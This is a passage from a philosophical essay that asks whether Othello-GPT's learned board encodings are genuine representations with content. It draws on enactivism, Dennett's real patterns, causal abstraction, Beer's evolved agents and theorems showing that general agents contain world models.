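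The comparison with a map does little to weaken premise (4). A map of Toronto knows nothing, but it has content and can be wrong about a street. So one can deny that Othello-GPT knows how to play and still say that it represents the board, accurately or inaccurately. Goddu and colleagues could answer that the map has content only because people use it, and that the network's states likewise have only the content researchers give them. But training shaped Othello-GPT's codes for use by the network's own later layers before any researcher probed them, whereas no part of a paper map uses the map.

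Enactivists also argue that prediction can't produce an understanding of causes. Someone who repeatedly sees green, yellow and red light on a wall can predict the next colour without knowing that a traffic light outside produces the sequence or what would change it. People learn about causes by acting and seeing what difference their actions make.

Unlike the lights in Goddu and colleagues' traffic-light example, every item in an Othello transcript records an action, and in the synthetic games a program chose these actions at random from the legal moves. Random choice helps to separate the effects of an action from whatever led to it, which is why scientists use random assignment in experiments. The transcripts therefore contain good evidence about what each move makes possible later. Othello-GPT has never made a move that changed a board, so it lacks the kind of learning that Goddu and colleagues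 describe. But their example doesn't show that data about other players' actions are useless for learning what those actions do.

Much of the related criticism concerns language and applies poorly to a board game. Abeba Birhane and Marek McGann argue in *Large Models of What?* (2024) that claims about the linguistic agency of language models assume that a language is complete and that data can capture all of it. Their example is "algospeak", the coded wording that people adopt in tightly controlled online spaces. This wording changes with people's circumstances, so a fixed collection of text misses part of what they are doing. Othello, by contrast, has fixed rules, and the transcript determines every position, so the assumption of completeness is reasonable there.

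Durt, Froese and Fuchs attribute the abilities of language models to patterns in their training text. Much of the meaning of language lies in common patterns of use, so a model of those patterns can produce sensible text without having mental capacities. This explanation fits the radical enactivist view that content begins with shared practices, and it gives a reason not to treat a chatbot's fluent answers as evidence of content in its hidden states. But a list of random Othello moves contains no conversation that could be the source of a network's meaning. If the board codes have correctness conditions, those conditions must come from the rules of the game, the role of the codes in the network and the history of training.

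The requirement that a system be alive applies to both kinds of network. Downes, who disagrees with Birhane and McGann, writes in *Large Language Models (LLMs)* that their enactive view is based on embodiment, participation and precariousness. A precarious system has to keep itself going and can fail to. An animal that misjudges where food is may starve, while Othello-GPT loses nothing by predicting an illegal move. Training changes its weights after such an error, but the network has no interest in avoiding the change.

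Probing or editing a network can't answer this objection, because it would apply just as strongly to a network with a perfect internal model of the board. The objection concerns what makes a system a subject, and it bears mainly on premise (5), the step from networks to minds. To use it against premise (4), an enactivist would have to show that a state can be incorrect only if the error matters to the system. That is a possible view, but Goddu and colleagues don't establish it.

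Enactivists also disagree about what the success of language models implies. *Sense-Making Reconsidered* presents a dilemma for enactivists who thought that skilled language use requires "sense-making", the meaningful perspective of a living being. Either language models are sense-makers despite not being alive, or skilled language use doesn't require sense-making. The second option would threaten the enactive claim that human cognition is closely connected to lived experience, so the preprint accepts the first and describes language models as a new, non-biological kind of sense-maker. Hutto and Myin need not accept this, because they can say that language models produce sentences with public meanings using states that have no content of their own.

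### How premise (4) stands

Premise (4) is that a state which does the job of a representation has content. Probes and edits don't establish this premise, because an enactivist can explain all their results using only structures that match a board and affect the predicted moves. The premise has to rest on a theory of function, according to which training gave the codes something they are supposed to match, so they are wrong when they don't match it.

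Given such a theory, the premise is plausible for Othello-GPT. The codes have correctness conditions, and these are unusually definite because the rules of the game fix the state of every square. The codes don't have the full logical powers of thoughts expressed in language, and nothing in the experiments suggests that their correctness matters to the network. Anyone who thinks content requires either of these should reject the premise. But the hard problem began with only correctness conditions, so Hutto and Myin would need to defend the further requirement separately.

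Othello-GPT therefore does not refute radical enactivism, but it makes the position harder to defend by appeal to covariation alone. The network's states have a target, a history of correction, and effects that depend on how well they match that target. An enactivist has to explain why this is not enough for the states to be right or wrong.

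## Real patterns and instrumentalist readings of learned world models

Someone unpersuaded by either side of the argument about correctness can be an instrumentalist instead. An instrumentalist holds that "the network has D4 as White's" is useful for predicting Othello-GPT's moves but commits nobody to a representation inside the network. An anti-representationalist might then be able to accept all the experiments without giving up their position. Whether this works depends partly on how closely a description must correspond to something real to be useful.

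### Dennett's test for a real pattern

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, compares beliefs with centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is a mathematical point, not a part of any object, but physicists have good reason to talk about it. Dennett's "lost sock center", the middle of the smallest sphere containing every sock he has ever lost, is just as well defined but useless. He thinks beliefs are real in the way that useful abstractions are, and uses six pictures to explain what this means.

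Each picture consists of 900 dots in ten rows. A program printed ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, which produces five black bars, but it also got some of the dots wrong at random. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. The alternative is to state the rule and list the exceptions. If a fraction p of the dots is wrong, the exceptions take about

900 × H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

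Specifying which dots are wrong takes 73 bits if 1 per cent of them are wrong and 730 if 25 per cent are. If half are wrong, it takes the full 900, so the rule saves nothing. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the complete list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

People can often use a pattern without listing its exceptions. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and allows for many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one that also predicts some of what Jones treats as noise. Both can get rich, and Jones may do better because his method is quicker. Dennett concludes that two different patterns in the same data can be equally real.

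### How short the board description is

An Othello square is empty or holds one of two kinds of disc, so a full board takes at most

64 × log₂ 3 ≈ 101 bits

One layer of Othello-GPT produces 512 numbers at each move. At 16 bits per number, that is 8,192 bits, about 80 times as many as are needed to record the board. Those numbers can't be recovered from the board, so the board isn't a compressed copy of them. Dennett treats high-level models as compressed versions of a system's detailed behaviour, and *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) argues that the practice of data science complicates this view.

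The transcript determines all 512 numbers and is also short. Each square gets at most one move, so even a full game takes no more than log₂(60!), or about 272 bits. But computing the network's predictions from the transcript requires the network itself, which has 25.3 million parameters according to Cao and colleagues. Computing the legal moves from the board requires only the rules of Othello, which fit into a short program. Most of the saving comes from replacing the network with the rules.

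The saving matters little if the predictions are bad. In ordinary games, the network's top-rated move is illegal only about once in 10,000 moves. Li and colleagues' edits allow a rough estimate of how much information is needed to correct errors when someone has changed the board inside the network. Suppose ten moves are legal on the edited board and an observer wants to describe the network's ten top-rated moves. Correcting one mistake means swapping one of the ten for one of the other 50 squares, which takes about 9 bits to specify. The average of 0.12 errors amounts to 0.06 swaps per position, plus a fraction of a bit to mark which positions need correcting. An observer who ignored the edit would need about 1.3 swaps per position.

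| How the observer describes the ten moves | Approximate bits per position |
|---|---|
| Lists them without using a board | 36 |
| Starts from the legal moves on the original board and corrects errors | 12 |
| Starts from the legal moves on the edited board and corrects errors | 1 |

These figures leave out the size of the probe, and Dennett warns against this kind of omission. One could transmit a whole picture by sending just the letter "F", but only to someone who already had a list matching names to pictures. Millhouse (2021) builds this concern into the criterion, proposing that a system instantiates a pattern well if a short program can compute the interpretation. The linear probe that Hazineh and colleagues describe turns 512 numbers into three scores for each of 64 squares, which takes 98,304 weights. That is about 0.4 per cent of the network's parameter count, and the same weights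 work for every position. A decoder might be shorter still if it treated squares and colours as distinct concepts, a distinction that Lee and colleagues emphasise.

The remaining errors increase towards the end of the game, where the network relies partly on shortcuts. An observer who learned those shortcuts could do better, as Brown does. How much errors matter also depends on who chooses the games. Someone who bet that Balogh and Jelasity's chess networks would make legal moves would do well in ordinary games, but could lose heavily in games chosen by an adversary.

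### Patterns in behaviour and patterns inside

Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs are real only if the pattern in a person's behaviour comes from a cleaner pattern of structures in the brain, which noise then partly hides. Dennett replied that many small processes can produce an orderly result without containing a clean copy of it. He made another set of pictures by starting with blurred bars and repeatedly recolouring dots to match the majority in small groups of neighbours. This produced sharp edges, although no single step drew an edge.

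Othello-GPT combines features of both accounts. Its many local rules resemble the voting dots, because each is unreliable and the board emerges from their combined effect. But the pattern is also in the network's activations as well as its behaviour: a probe finds it there, and editing it changes the moves. This is more than Dennett requires for a real pattern, but less than the perfectly clean inner original Fodor had in mind.

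McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, argues that Dennett's criterion can't separate real patterns from bogus ones. Any set of data E is the sum of any pattern you like and whatever is left over:

E = A + R_A = B + R_B

Oceanographers, for example, find separate patterns in sea levels that come from the Earth's rotation, variations in gravity, tides, and winds. How well a pattern compresses the data depends on the noise that accompanies it, so changing the other causes can change which pattern compresses the data best. McAllister concludes that all patterns are real.

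If so, calling the board a real pattern establishes little, because a board on which discs never flip is a real pattern too, even though it would often give the wrong legal moves. An explanation of Othello-GPT should use the pattern that still predicts the network's behaviour after an experimenter changes its activations. Dennett himself says that whoever finds a predictive pattern of the kind he describes has discovered a causal power, which others can test by changing one thing at a time. For example, a sign reading "Free Lunch" draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing its meaning affects the crowd more than changing its lettering does.

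### Between realism and denial

Frances Egan is a realist about vehicles but not about content. As Mace and Roskies explain in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, her account uses two mappings. One picks out vehicles among a system's physical states, and the other assigns those vehicles to the inputs and outputs of a mathematical function. She treats claims about what the vehicles represent as an "intentional gloss", which connects the computation to what the scientist wants to explain but is not part of the theory.

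For Othello-GPT, the theory might be that certain directions in the activations carry 64 values, each 0, 1 or 2, and that later layers use them to compute which of 60 outputs to favour. The claim that the values stand for discs would be gloss. This fits the earlier example of two lords competing for 64 villages by Othello's rules, in which the computation stays the same under a different gloss. In her *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan similarly separates theory from gloss because scientists want theories that hold even where a particular gloss doesn't apply.

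A fictionalist goes further and treats talk of representations as a useful pretence. Mark Sprevak explored this view of neural representations in 2013, though he also raised serious objections to it. A fictionalist about Othello-GPT has to explain why some stories work much better than others. The story about villages works exactly as well as the one about discs, but a story in which discs never flip does not. The successful stories share a structure, and the probes and edits are evidence that the network has that structure. So fictionalism is plausible for the discs and much less plausible for the 64 values and their effects.

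Pragmatists ask what representational talk is for. According to *Representations are (still) theoretical posits* (Drayson 2025), the philosopher Rosa Cao holds that the representations we should accept depend on our interests and on the probes we use to detect them. On Cao's view, a state is usable as a representation to the degree that changing it produces matching changes in the content that behaviour reflects. Othello-GPT's codes score well by this measure.

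Andrew Richmond's *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?* proposes to explain how representational notions help neuroscientists without first defining a property of being a representation. Neuroscientists use these notions partly to pick out certain relationships as important. A rat's place cells correlate with the direction it is about to take as well as with its location, but describing them as representing places helps researchers model how the rat navigates. Richmond doesn't deny that such a property exists, but he argues that we can understand why these explanations work without knowing what it is. By this standard, the description "D4 is mine" is worth using because it helps researchers choose which activations to change and predict the result.

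### Finding vehicles without assigning content

Mace and Roskies object that Egan can't be a realist about vehicles while leaving content out of the theory. Neuroscientists have to find the vehicles. They look for activity that correlates with something, provisionally treat it as representing that thing, and then revise their view of the vehicle, its content and its function together. They may decide, for example, that the vehicle is the timing of a neuron's firing rather than its rate, or a population of neurons rather than a single cell.

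Nanda and colleagues had up to 3.5 million games for training their Othello probes, but they could not have learned which labels to use from any amount of data. They found the representational vehicle by hypothesizing that the network sorts discs into "mine" and "yours".

Egan replies that the things scientists correlate with neural activity help determine content but are not themselves content. A provisional attribution of content, such as saying that certain cells in the visual cortex represent edges, can guide the search for a vehicle without being an essential property of it. The probes support her on this point. The training procedure receives three class numbers for each square. It needs a way to sort positions into groups but doesn't need an interpretation of those groups, so it would find the same weights if the classes were called "loyal to this lord", "loyal to that lord" and "neutral".

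Mace and Roskies could answer that there are countless ways to sort positions, and that researchers chose this one because they were thinking about a board. Unsupervised methods can partly test this objection. A sparse autoencoder learns, without labels, to rebuild a network's activations from a few features at a time, drawn from a large dictionary. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* trained such dictionaries on Othello and chess networks and only then scored how well their features could reconstruct the board. The method doesn't guarantee good scores. Features from the first layer of the chess network, where probes find very little information about the board, scored 0.01 on a scale where linear probes reach 0.98.

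So researchers can look for candidate vehicles before deciding what they represent, but they still need the board to tell which ones matter. Mace and Roskies have shown that content guides discovery, but not that the directions in Othello-GPT would lack their effects if nobody had interpreted them.

### Whether editing a representation proves that it exists

Some philosophers think experiments can settle the matter more directly. Ian Hacking argued that physicists should believe in electrons because they can use them to change other things, even if their theories about electrons change. As he put it, "if you can spray them, they are real." Thomson and Piccinini applied this idea to the brain in 2018. In one of their examples, researchers electrically stimulated monkey neurons that respond to motion in a particular direction, and the monkeys moved their eyes in that direction more often. Adding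 "D4 is mine" to Othello-GPT's activations is a very similar experiment.

In *Entity realism about Mental Representations*, Nanay sets two conditions for counting a state as a representation. Changing the state must directly affect behaviour, and it must not be possible to explain the effect by non-representational processing of sensory input. The second condition rules out a sunflower bud that follows the sun. One of Nanay's examples involves two British brands of matches, one sold in a box 25 per cent larger than the other. When people reached for a replica of the smaller box enlarged to the size of the larger one, they opened their hands less than they did for the genuine large box, so their grip reflected what they knew about the brands as well as what they saw. In another example, someone looks at a cup, closes their eyes, hears that a friend has moved it ten centimetres to the left,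 and picks it up. Nanay sees no way to explain how the person combines a remembered location with a spoken sentence unless both are representations.

Drayson objects that Nanay's experimenters changed boxes and cups and only inferred the effect on inner states. The monkey experiments did change neurons, but that only shows that the neurons are real and affect eye movements. Calling their activity a representation of motion adds the claim that it has content, which electrodes do not detect. Even deciding that two bursts of activity are the same representation requires a theory of what makes them the same. Opponents of representation can accept every result and say that the researchers manipulated something other than representations.

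The same objection applies to the edits to Othello-GPT's activations, and Nanay's second condition doesn't help much to answer it. An edit doesn't change the transcript, so the change in the moves can't come from processing the input, but it could still come from non-representational processing of the altered activations. The network also doesn't combine differently coded sources the way the person reaching for the cup does.

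But Drayson allows that representations could be real. Scientific realists believe in the entities that their best theories posit, and Drayson argues that we should accept representations only on the same grounds. On this view, the edits are evidence for a theory that posits representations, but we still have to ask whether a theory without representations explains the edits as well.

### What causal abstraction adds

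To compare such theories, it helps to say exactly when a high-level description fits a mechanism. The earlier comparison between Othello-GPT and a program that keeps a board was a rough version of causal abstraction. Geiger and colleagues state the condition exactly:

τ(Run(L after edit i)) = Run(H after edit ω(i))

L is the network and H is the simpler program. The map τ translates states of the network into states of the program, and ω translates edits to the network into edits to the program. If the edit i adds the vector for "D4 is mine", ω(i) writes "mine" in the program's entry for D4. The condition holds if editing the network and then translating gives the same result as translating the edit and then running the program. Dennett's criterion requires only a short description of some data, but this condition also requires the description to be right about what would happen if things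 were different.

The condition is too easy to meet if any translation is allowed. According to Geiger and colleagues, Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under fairly weak assumptions, for any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task, there is a translation under which the network implements the algorithm. These translations are extremely contrived, and Sutter and colleagues had great difficulty finding them in practice.

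Geiger and colleagues suggest favouring translations that predict behaviour in new cases. Suppose a child is shown two shapes and two faces, and can tell whether both pairs match or neither does, as opposed to only one matching. If she does this by judging each pair and comparing the judgements, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces, provided she can tell the arrows apart. A translation that uses the system's own encoding is more likely to support such predictions, which is one reason to prefer simple linear translations. In a network trained on a task like the child's, rotating the activations of one layer was enough to reveal the expected algorithm.

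Othello-GPT does well by this standard. The translation is linear, and edits based on it work for boards that legal play never reaches. The fit is only approximate, though. Geiger and colleagues want edits to be modular, so that changing one variable leaves the others unchanged, but Baldwin's edit to A1 also flipped the disc on B2.

Causal abstraction supports premises (2) and (3) much more than premise (4). Geiger and colleagues explain how intermediate states could inherit content from their place in a computation, but they assume for simplicity that the inputs and outputs already have content. For Othello-GPT, part of the dispute is whether a move token is about a board square or a village.

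### Rescue or concession

Instrumentalism does little to help anti-representationalists such as van Gelder, who want to explain cognition without representations. Someone who predicts the results of edits by consulting a board has used a representational description, and calling that description a convenience doesn't supply a non-representational one. The complete list of parameters would predict the network perfectly, but it is far too long to be a serious alternative. Dennett makes the same point against Paul Churchland's hope that neuroscience will replace talk of beliefs. The local rules are a more promising alternative, but *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* states them in terms of which player's discs are on which squares. A non-representational theory would need a description that is about as short as the board description, predicts the results of edits equally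 well, and doesn't refer to the board.

Radical enactivists gain more, because if Egan is right, the structures in Othello-GPT are real and researchers add their content, which is nearly what Hutto and Myin would say. But Egan applies her account to perception and everyday talk of beliefs as well as to neuroscience, so it doesn't support their view that content is genuine in people who share a language and absent elsewhere. Dennett's account doesn't support that division either. He thinks beliefs are real because describing people in terms of them is much more efficient than tracking their neurons, and the board in Othello-GPT meets the same kind of standard. An enactivist who accepts his standard for human beliefs would need a further reason not to apply it to the network.

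## From artificial networks to organisms

Suppose that Othello-GPT does represent its board, and that these representations have content. Premise (5), the step from such networks to minds, could still be read in three ways. It could be an existence proof that training on prediction alone can produce representations, a claim that any system that does certain tasks well must form representations, or a claim that animal brains have representations too.

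The existence proof weakens arguments that representation requires a designer, a body or a language. Radical enactivists, who hold that content arises only with shared practices, would lose their reason for denying it to basic minds, although animals might lack content for some other reason. Brooks's position would be unaffected, because he never meant his robots to show that inner models are impossible. The claim about pressure would weaken van Gelder's general case for dynamics, but only for tasks of the relevant kind. Only the claim about brains contradicts the view that animals manage without representations, and evidence from an artificial network supports that claim less directly than it supports the others.

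### A network that cannot look

The best reason to doubt that the Othello-GPT result extends to animals is that Othello-GPT never receives a board, whereas Brooks's robots could always sense their surroundings. A robot that can remeasure its distance to a chair doesn't need a stored record of the chair, and the record might be out of date anyway. This is what Brooks meant by using the world as its own best model. Someone who thinks systems form inner models only when they can't sense the world should expect a network with no view of the board to form one.

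An anti-representationalist could therefore have predicted the result, which makes it weak evidence against their view of animals. Let E be the finding that Othello-GPT encodes the board, A the view that animals mostly manage without representations, and R the view that they mostly rely on them. By Bayes' theorem,

P(A | E) / P(R | E) = [P(E | A) / P(E | R)] × [P(A) / P(R)]

If, for illustration, E had a probability of 0.8 under A and 0.95 under R, someone who began with even odds between the two views should move only to about 46 per cent for A and 54 per cent for R. Such predictions are easy to make after the fact, but Clark and Toribio's "representation-hungry" problems already covered this case.

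But looking again helps only if it reveals the information the system needs. Othello-GPT has access to every earlier move each time it makes a prediction, but no single move shows the present colour of the disc on D4. An animal can see a rock in its path, but not the predator behind the rock or what a rival will do next. Similarly, the chess network Leela receives the whole board but still encodes future moves.

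Experimenters could test Brooks's idea by training a network on Othello transcripts and letting it look up the contents of any square for a small penalty. If inner models only make up for missing access, the network's encoding of the board should fade as the penalty approaches zero. If the encoding remained even without a penalty, that result would be much harder to predict from anti-representationalism.

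### Beer's agents

Randall Beer's simulated agents are a useful contrast because they can keep looking. One of them moves left and right while an object falls towards it, and has to catch circles and avoid diamonds. Its network has 14 units. Seven receive input from distance sensors, five connect to one another in the middle, and two control movement. Beer found the weights by simulated evolution, which repeatedly varies the most successful networks. Each unit's state y changes continuously:

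τᵢ dyᵢ/dt = −yᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ σ(yⱼ + θⱼ) + Iᵢ

Here τᵢ sets how slowly unit i responds, wⱼᵢ is the weight of the connection from unit j, σ is a fixed S-shaped function, θⱼ is a constant and Iᵢ is the input from a sensor. The input depends on the agent's position, which depends on the motor units, so the network influences its own later input. Othello-GPT has no such loop, because its predictions did not affect its training transcripts.

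In his 2003 analysis, Beer found that the agent centres itself below the object and sweeps back and forth before staying or moving away, rather than classifying the object after a single look. When Beer swapped one shape for the other during the fall, an early swap changed the agent's final action and a late one didn't, so the decision formed gradually as the agent scanned. His explanation describes how the network's state and the agent's movements affect each other over time, and doesn't need a unit that stands for "circle".

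Clark, in *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, called the paper a "tour de force" and saw it as an attempt to start applying dynamical explanation to behaviour that seems to suit a more traditional analysis into sub-problems. Fitzpatrick explains in *Anatomy of a Martian Iguana* that Beer hoped careful study of such agents would provide empirical evidence about the role of representation. Brancazio and Meyer (2023), in *Minimal model explanations of cognition*, argue that the models expose mistaken assumptions about what certain behaviours require.

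This too is an existence proof, with the same limits as the one from Othello-GPT. A network of 14 units can tell circles from diamonds by scanning, but this doesn't show that a cat does it that way. The task is also an easy case for anti-representationalists, because the object stays in view until the end.

Beer and Paul Williams studied a harder task, described in the abstract of the talk *Information and dynamics in brain-body-environment systems* at the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences. Two objects fall one after the other, and the agent has to catch the second only if it is smaller than the first. The agent can't look at the first object again because it is gone by the time the agent has to choose. Some agents evolved largely disembodied strategies and others strongly embodied ones. An embodied strategy could leave the agent further to one side after a larger first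 object, so that the agent's position preserved the object's size.

A task can therefore force a system to retain information about something absent without forcing its nervous system to store it. This fits Beer's view in *Information and Dynamics in Brain-Body-Environment Systems* that the proper unit of analysis is the brain, body and environment together. A representationalist could say that the agent's position represents the size of the first object, much as a knot in a handkerchief can represent an errand, but this would not be the inner kind of representation that anti-representationalists deny. Beer and Williams also used information theory to trace how information about the task is combined in the agents' decisions. The success of a dynamical explanation therefore doesn't rule out an informational one.

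### Too many possible inputs

The neuroscientist Russell Poldrack argues for the claims about both pressure and brains. A greyscale pixel has 256 possible values, so two pixels have 65,536 possible combinations. For n pixels the number is

256ⁿ

and a photograph of Poldrack's cat has about 1.5 million pixels. A system that learned the right response to each image separately would never see more than a tiny fraction of them. Even a fruit fly, with about 5,600 photoreceptors, has this problem. Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*, concludes that any organism that behaves intelligently must contain representations that reflect the structure of the world, because only such structure lets it generalise from one input to another.

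The argument is convincing against look-up tables, but a system can match the structure of the world without representing it. The image-recognition networks that Poldrack discusses apply the same small filters all over an image. This suits a world in which a cat on the left looks much like a cat on the right, but no state of the network has to stand for that fact. Similarly, a fish's shape suits the water it swims in without representing it. Poldrack allows that evolution may have built much of the useful structure into the brain's architecture, and such structure needn't consist of states that stand for things.

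He tries to show that the states in these systems do more than react. Cells in the pancreas respond reliably to blood sugar, with electrical activity much like that of neurons, but he agrees that few philosophers would say these cells represent blood sugar the way brains represent what we think about. He thinks visual areas are different because their layers combine simple features into complex ones, much as visible objects are made of parts.

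Poldrack also proposes a way to identify errors. A tiny change to a picture of a panda can make a network label it a gibbon. He counts this as a real error, rather than a correct use of a state that means "gibbon or altered panda", because we know that the network was trained to give correct labels. This works well for a network trained on labels, but it is harder to apply to Othello-GPT, whose training objective is defined in terms of moves, not discs, or to a frog, which has no explicitly specified objective.

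Anderson and Champion (2021), in *Some dilemmas for an account of neural representation*, accept Poldrack's description of how neuroscientists use the word "representation", but deny that he shows the states it refers to are genuine representations. They think he must either narrow the term to the kind of state found in neural networks, which might separate neuroscience from psychology, or keep the broader psychological sense and accept that neither networks nor brains have been shown to contain representations of that kind. Their objection seems right about what his argument establishes. Poldrack's final definition requires only activity that is systematically related to the world's structure and plays a causal role in behaviour, and Hutto and Myin can accept that such activity exists without accepting that it has content.

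Poldrack's examples also limit the claim about pressure. He says dynamical approaches have led to greater insight into the motor system, and that some habits may depend on learning without a model. So an anti-representationalist about movement or habit could accept much of what he says about vision.

### Comparing networks with brains

If brains and networks solved the same problem with similar internal states, the case for transfer would be stronger. Poldrack describes experiments in which Daniel Yamins and James DiCarlo trained many networks to name objects in images, selected the best one, and compared its activations with recordings from monkeys that had seen the same images. The network's earlier layers best predicted activity in earlier visual areas, and its later layers did so for later areas, although it had not been trained on neural data.

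In 2019 Bashivan and colleagues used a network to design images that would strongly activate particular neurons in a monkey's visual area V4. The images made the neurons fire far more than any available natural image did. This is better evidence than a correlation, because the network correctly predicted the effect of new images. But these networks learned from labelled images, so although the results show that networks and brains can have similar states, they provide little evidence about whether prediction alone produces them.

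Similarity scores can also mislead. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, note that the method has produced contradictory findings, particularly in comparisons of primate vision with deep networks. For example, many image networks rely on texture, whereas people rely mostly on shape. Yet the similarities among activations in such networks can closely match those in primate visual cortex, perhaps because texture and shape often go together in natural images.

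Neuroscientists use decoders on brain activity much as researchers use probes on artificial networks. *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations* argues that using decoders to establish what the brain represents is problematic, and the same caution applied to the Othello and chess probes.

Neuroscientists now look for more than decodable activity. Pohl, Meyniel and Ma (2026) include a test of whether a response is "functional", meaning that it makes information available to other processes, such as those that turn it into movement. They call the fusiform face area's response to faces a classic example of representation, but what the area represents has been controversial. Poldrack recounts that it also became active when bird-watchers looked at birds and car experts looked at cars, which suggested that it might respond to expertise.

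Experiments on mice, like those on monkeys described earlier, resemble the Othello edits. Marshel and colleagues used light to activate selected neurons in the visual cortex, and the mice behaved as if they had seen something that wasn't there. Poldrack counts this as a state having its usual effect without its usual cause. Drayson's objection to the monkey experiments applies here too, but the mouse experiments are still much better evidence about animals than anything found in Othello-GPT.

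### What a general agent must contain

A theorem in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) offers a more general argument for pressure towards world models. Richens, Abel and colleagues set out to test Brooks's idea that the world is its own best model. By "world model" they mean an estimate of the probability P(s′ | s, a) that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. Othello-GPT's encoded board instead represents the current state of the game, not what would happen after a given action.

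The theorem assumes a world with a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and with probabilities that never change. The agent sees the current state completely and follows a fixed policy, which is a rule that takes a history and a goal and returns an action. For every goal with up to n steps, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its policy then determines an estimate P̂ for each transition, with

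|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose a push opens a stiff door 70 per cent of the time. The agent can aim to open it either at most r times in 100 pushes or more than r times, and each option requires a different first action. An optimal agent chooses "more than r" while r is below 70 and "at most r" once r reaches 70. Someone who watched only the agent's first actions could find the value of r at which it switches and infer that the door opens about 70 per cent of the time. For a less reliable agent with δ = 0.1 and goals of up to 101 steps, the formula guarantees an error of no more than about 0.07.

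Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the procedure in a simulated world with 20 states and five actions. Their trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

The theorem answers Brooks because it assumes the agent already has everything it could learn by looking. Seeing a door shows whether it is open, but not how often a push will open it, and an agent that can handle many different goals must make choices that reflect such facts. By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its first action can act optimally even though nothing about these probabilities can be inferred from its policy. Brooks's approach therefore remains possible for simple reactive behaviour.

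But a policy can contain a world model in this sense without containing any representations. The theorem applies to any agent that behaves well enough, whatever is inside it, even if that is just an enormous look-up table from histories and goals to actions. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show how the agent uses the model or what the agent knows. On its own, the theorem supports something like premise (1) for general agents, but not (2) or (3).

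Poldrack's argument partly fills this gap, because a table covering every history and goal would be far too large. A general agent must therefore have the information in a more compact form, which might be a set of states that work like Othello-GPT's codes for discs, but might also be many local rules or a dynamical system of the kind Beer studies. Together, the two arguments make representations in general agents more likely but not inevitable.

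*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and can't see the whole state, provided that δ is below one half. But the proof relies on goals about the real state of the world, which an agent can achieve without knowing that it has. If its goals concern only what it observes, the agent may not need to know the world at all. For instance, it has nothing to learn if everything looks the same. The proof also allows the agent unlimited time to wander at random, and Cifuentes warns that the result might fail if time mattered.

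Animals fit these assumptions unevenly. Evolution favours goals about the real world, since a frog gets no food from swallowing a pellet that looks like a fly. But time matters a great deal to a hungry or hunted animal, and animals live in environments that change. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) address change with a related theorem, which shows that an agent that performs well under a large set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model. The harder question is how general animals are. A cricket that flees from ultrasound is far from general enough to meet the condition, so the theorem implies nothing about it. A rat that can find new routes to several places comes closer.

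### Attunement and other ways of being intelligent

Ecological psychologists, who follow James Gibson, would describe what networks learn without mentioning representations. Gibson thought of information as structure in the light, sound and chemicals around an observer, which the observer can pick up directly. Claude Shannon's theory, the source of the entropy measure, concerns messages that reduce a receiver's uncertainty, and the receiver needs a list of possible messages and a code for reading them. Dennett complained that theories which treat the brain as such a receiver rely on a "loan of intelligence", because they assume an understanding that they ought to explain. If the brain must know the possible messages before it can perceive, it can't have learned them by perceiving.

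Davies-Barton, Raja and colleagues (2022), in *Debt-free intelligence*, ask whether autoencoders can avoid the loan of intelligence. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a layer with fewer units, which it can do only by exploiting regularities in the input. They describe the network as needing no code book because it becomes attuned to structure already in its surroundings, though one could also describe it as learning its own code book. They conclude that the brain, like the autoencoder, is not a communication system.

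Part of this account suits Othello-GPT surprisingly well. An Othello transcript determines the board, much as Gibson thought the light reaching an observer can specify the layout of a room, so one can say that training attuned the network to this structure. The edits are harder to describe this way. After an edit, the network predicts moves for a board that its transcript doesn't specify, so the relevant structure is in the activations. An ecological psychologist could reply that the edit merely disturbs an attuned system, but would still have to explain why the disturbed system follows the rules of Othello so closely.

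The problem of loans also reveals a difference between sequence-prediction networks and animals. Every item Othello-GPT receives comes from a list of 60 possible moves that people drew up for it. A newborn animal has no such list and has to pick out objects and events from a continuous stream of stimulation, partly by moving around. Autoencoders that learn from raw images may therefore be a better model of perception than Othello-GPT, even though we know much more about how Othello-GPT uses its internal states.

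The philosopher Dimitri Coelho Mollo (2025) gives another reason for caution. As Artiga and Martínez summarise his argument, AI can show us ways of being intelligent that differ from those of people and animals. His example is language models that pass difficult tests of their ability to combine concepts, seemingly without discrete, stable representations of those concepts, and perhaps without building the meaning of a combination from the meanings of its parts. If so, two systems can share an ability while using different computations and kinds of representation.

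This weakens both positive and negative inferences from networks to brains. Finding a representation of the board in Othello-GPT doesn't show that a person following a game from a list of moves has the same kind of representation, and finding a network that did the task without one wouldn't show that the person does too. The existence proof still holds, because it doesn't depend on networks resembling brains.

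### How far premise (5) holds

Premise (5) is true as an existence proof if premises (3) and (4) hold for Othello-GPT. The claim about pressure is plausible for tasks that depend on facts the current input doesn't show, and for agents that pursue many goals over many steps. It supports a need for information more strongly than a need for inner representations, because a body can sometimes store the information a task requires, as Beer's embodied agents show.

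The network experiments suggest where to look for representations in animals and help clarify what would count as good evidence, though they don't establish the claim about brains. A Brooks-style explanation is weakest when an animal has to act on something it can't currently perceive and its body and surroundings hold no record of it. If the animal represents that hidden fact, changing the relevant neural state should alter several different actions as a change in the fact would. Such results would count directly against anti-representationalism about the animal, without an argument from Othello.
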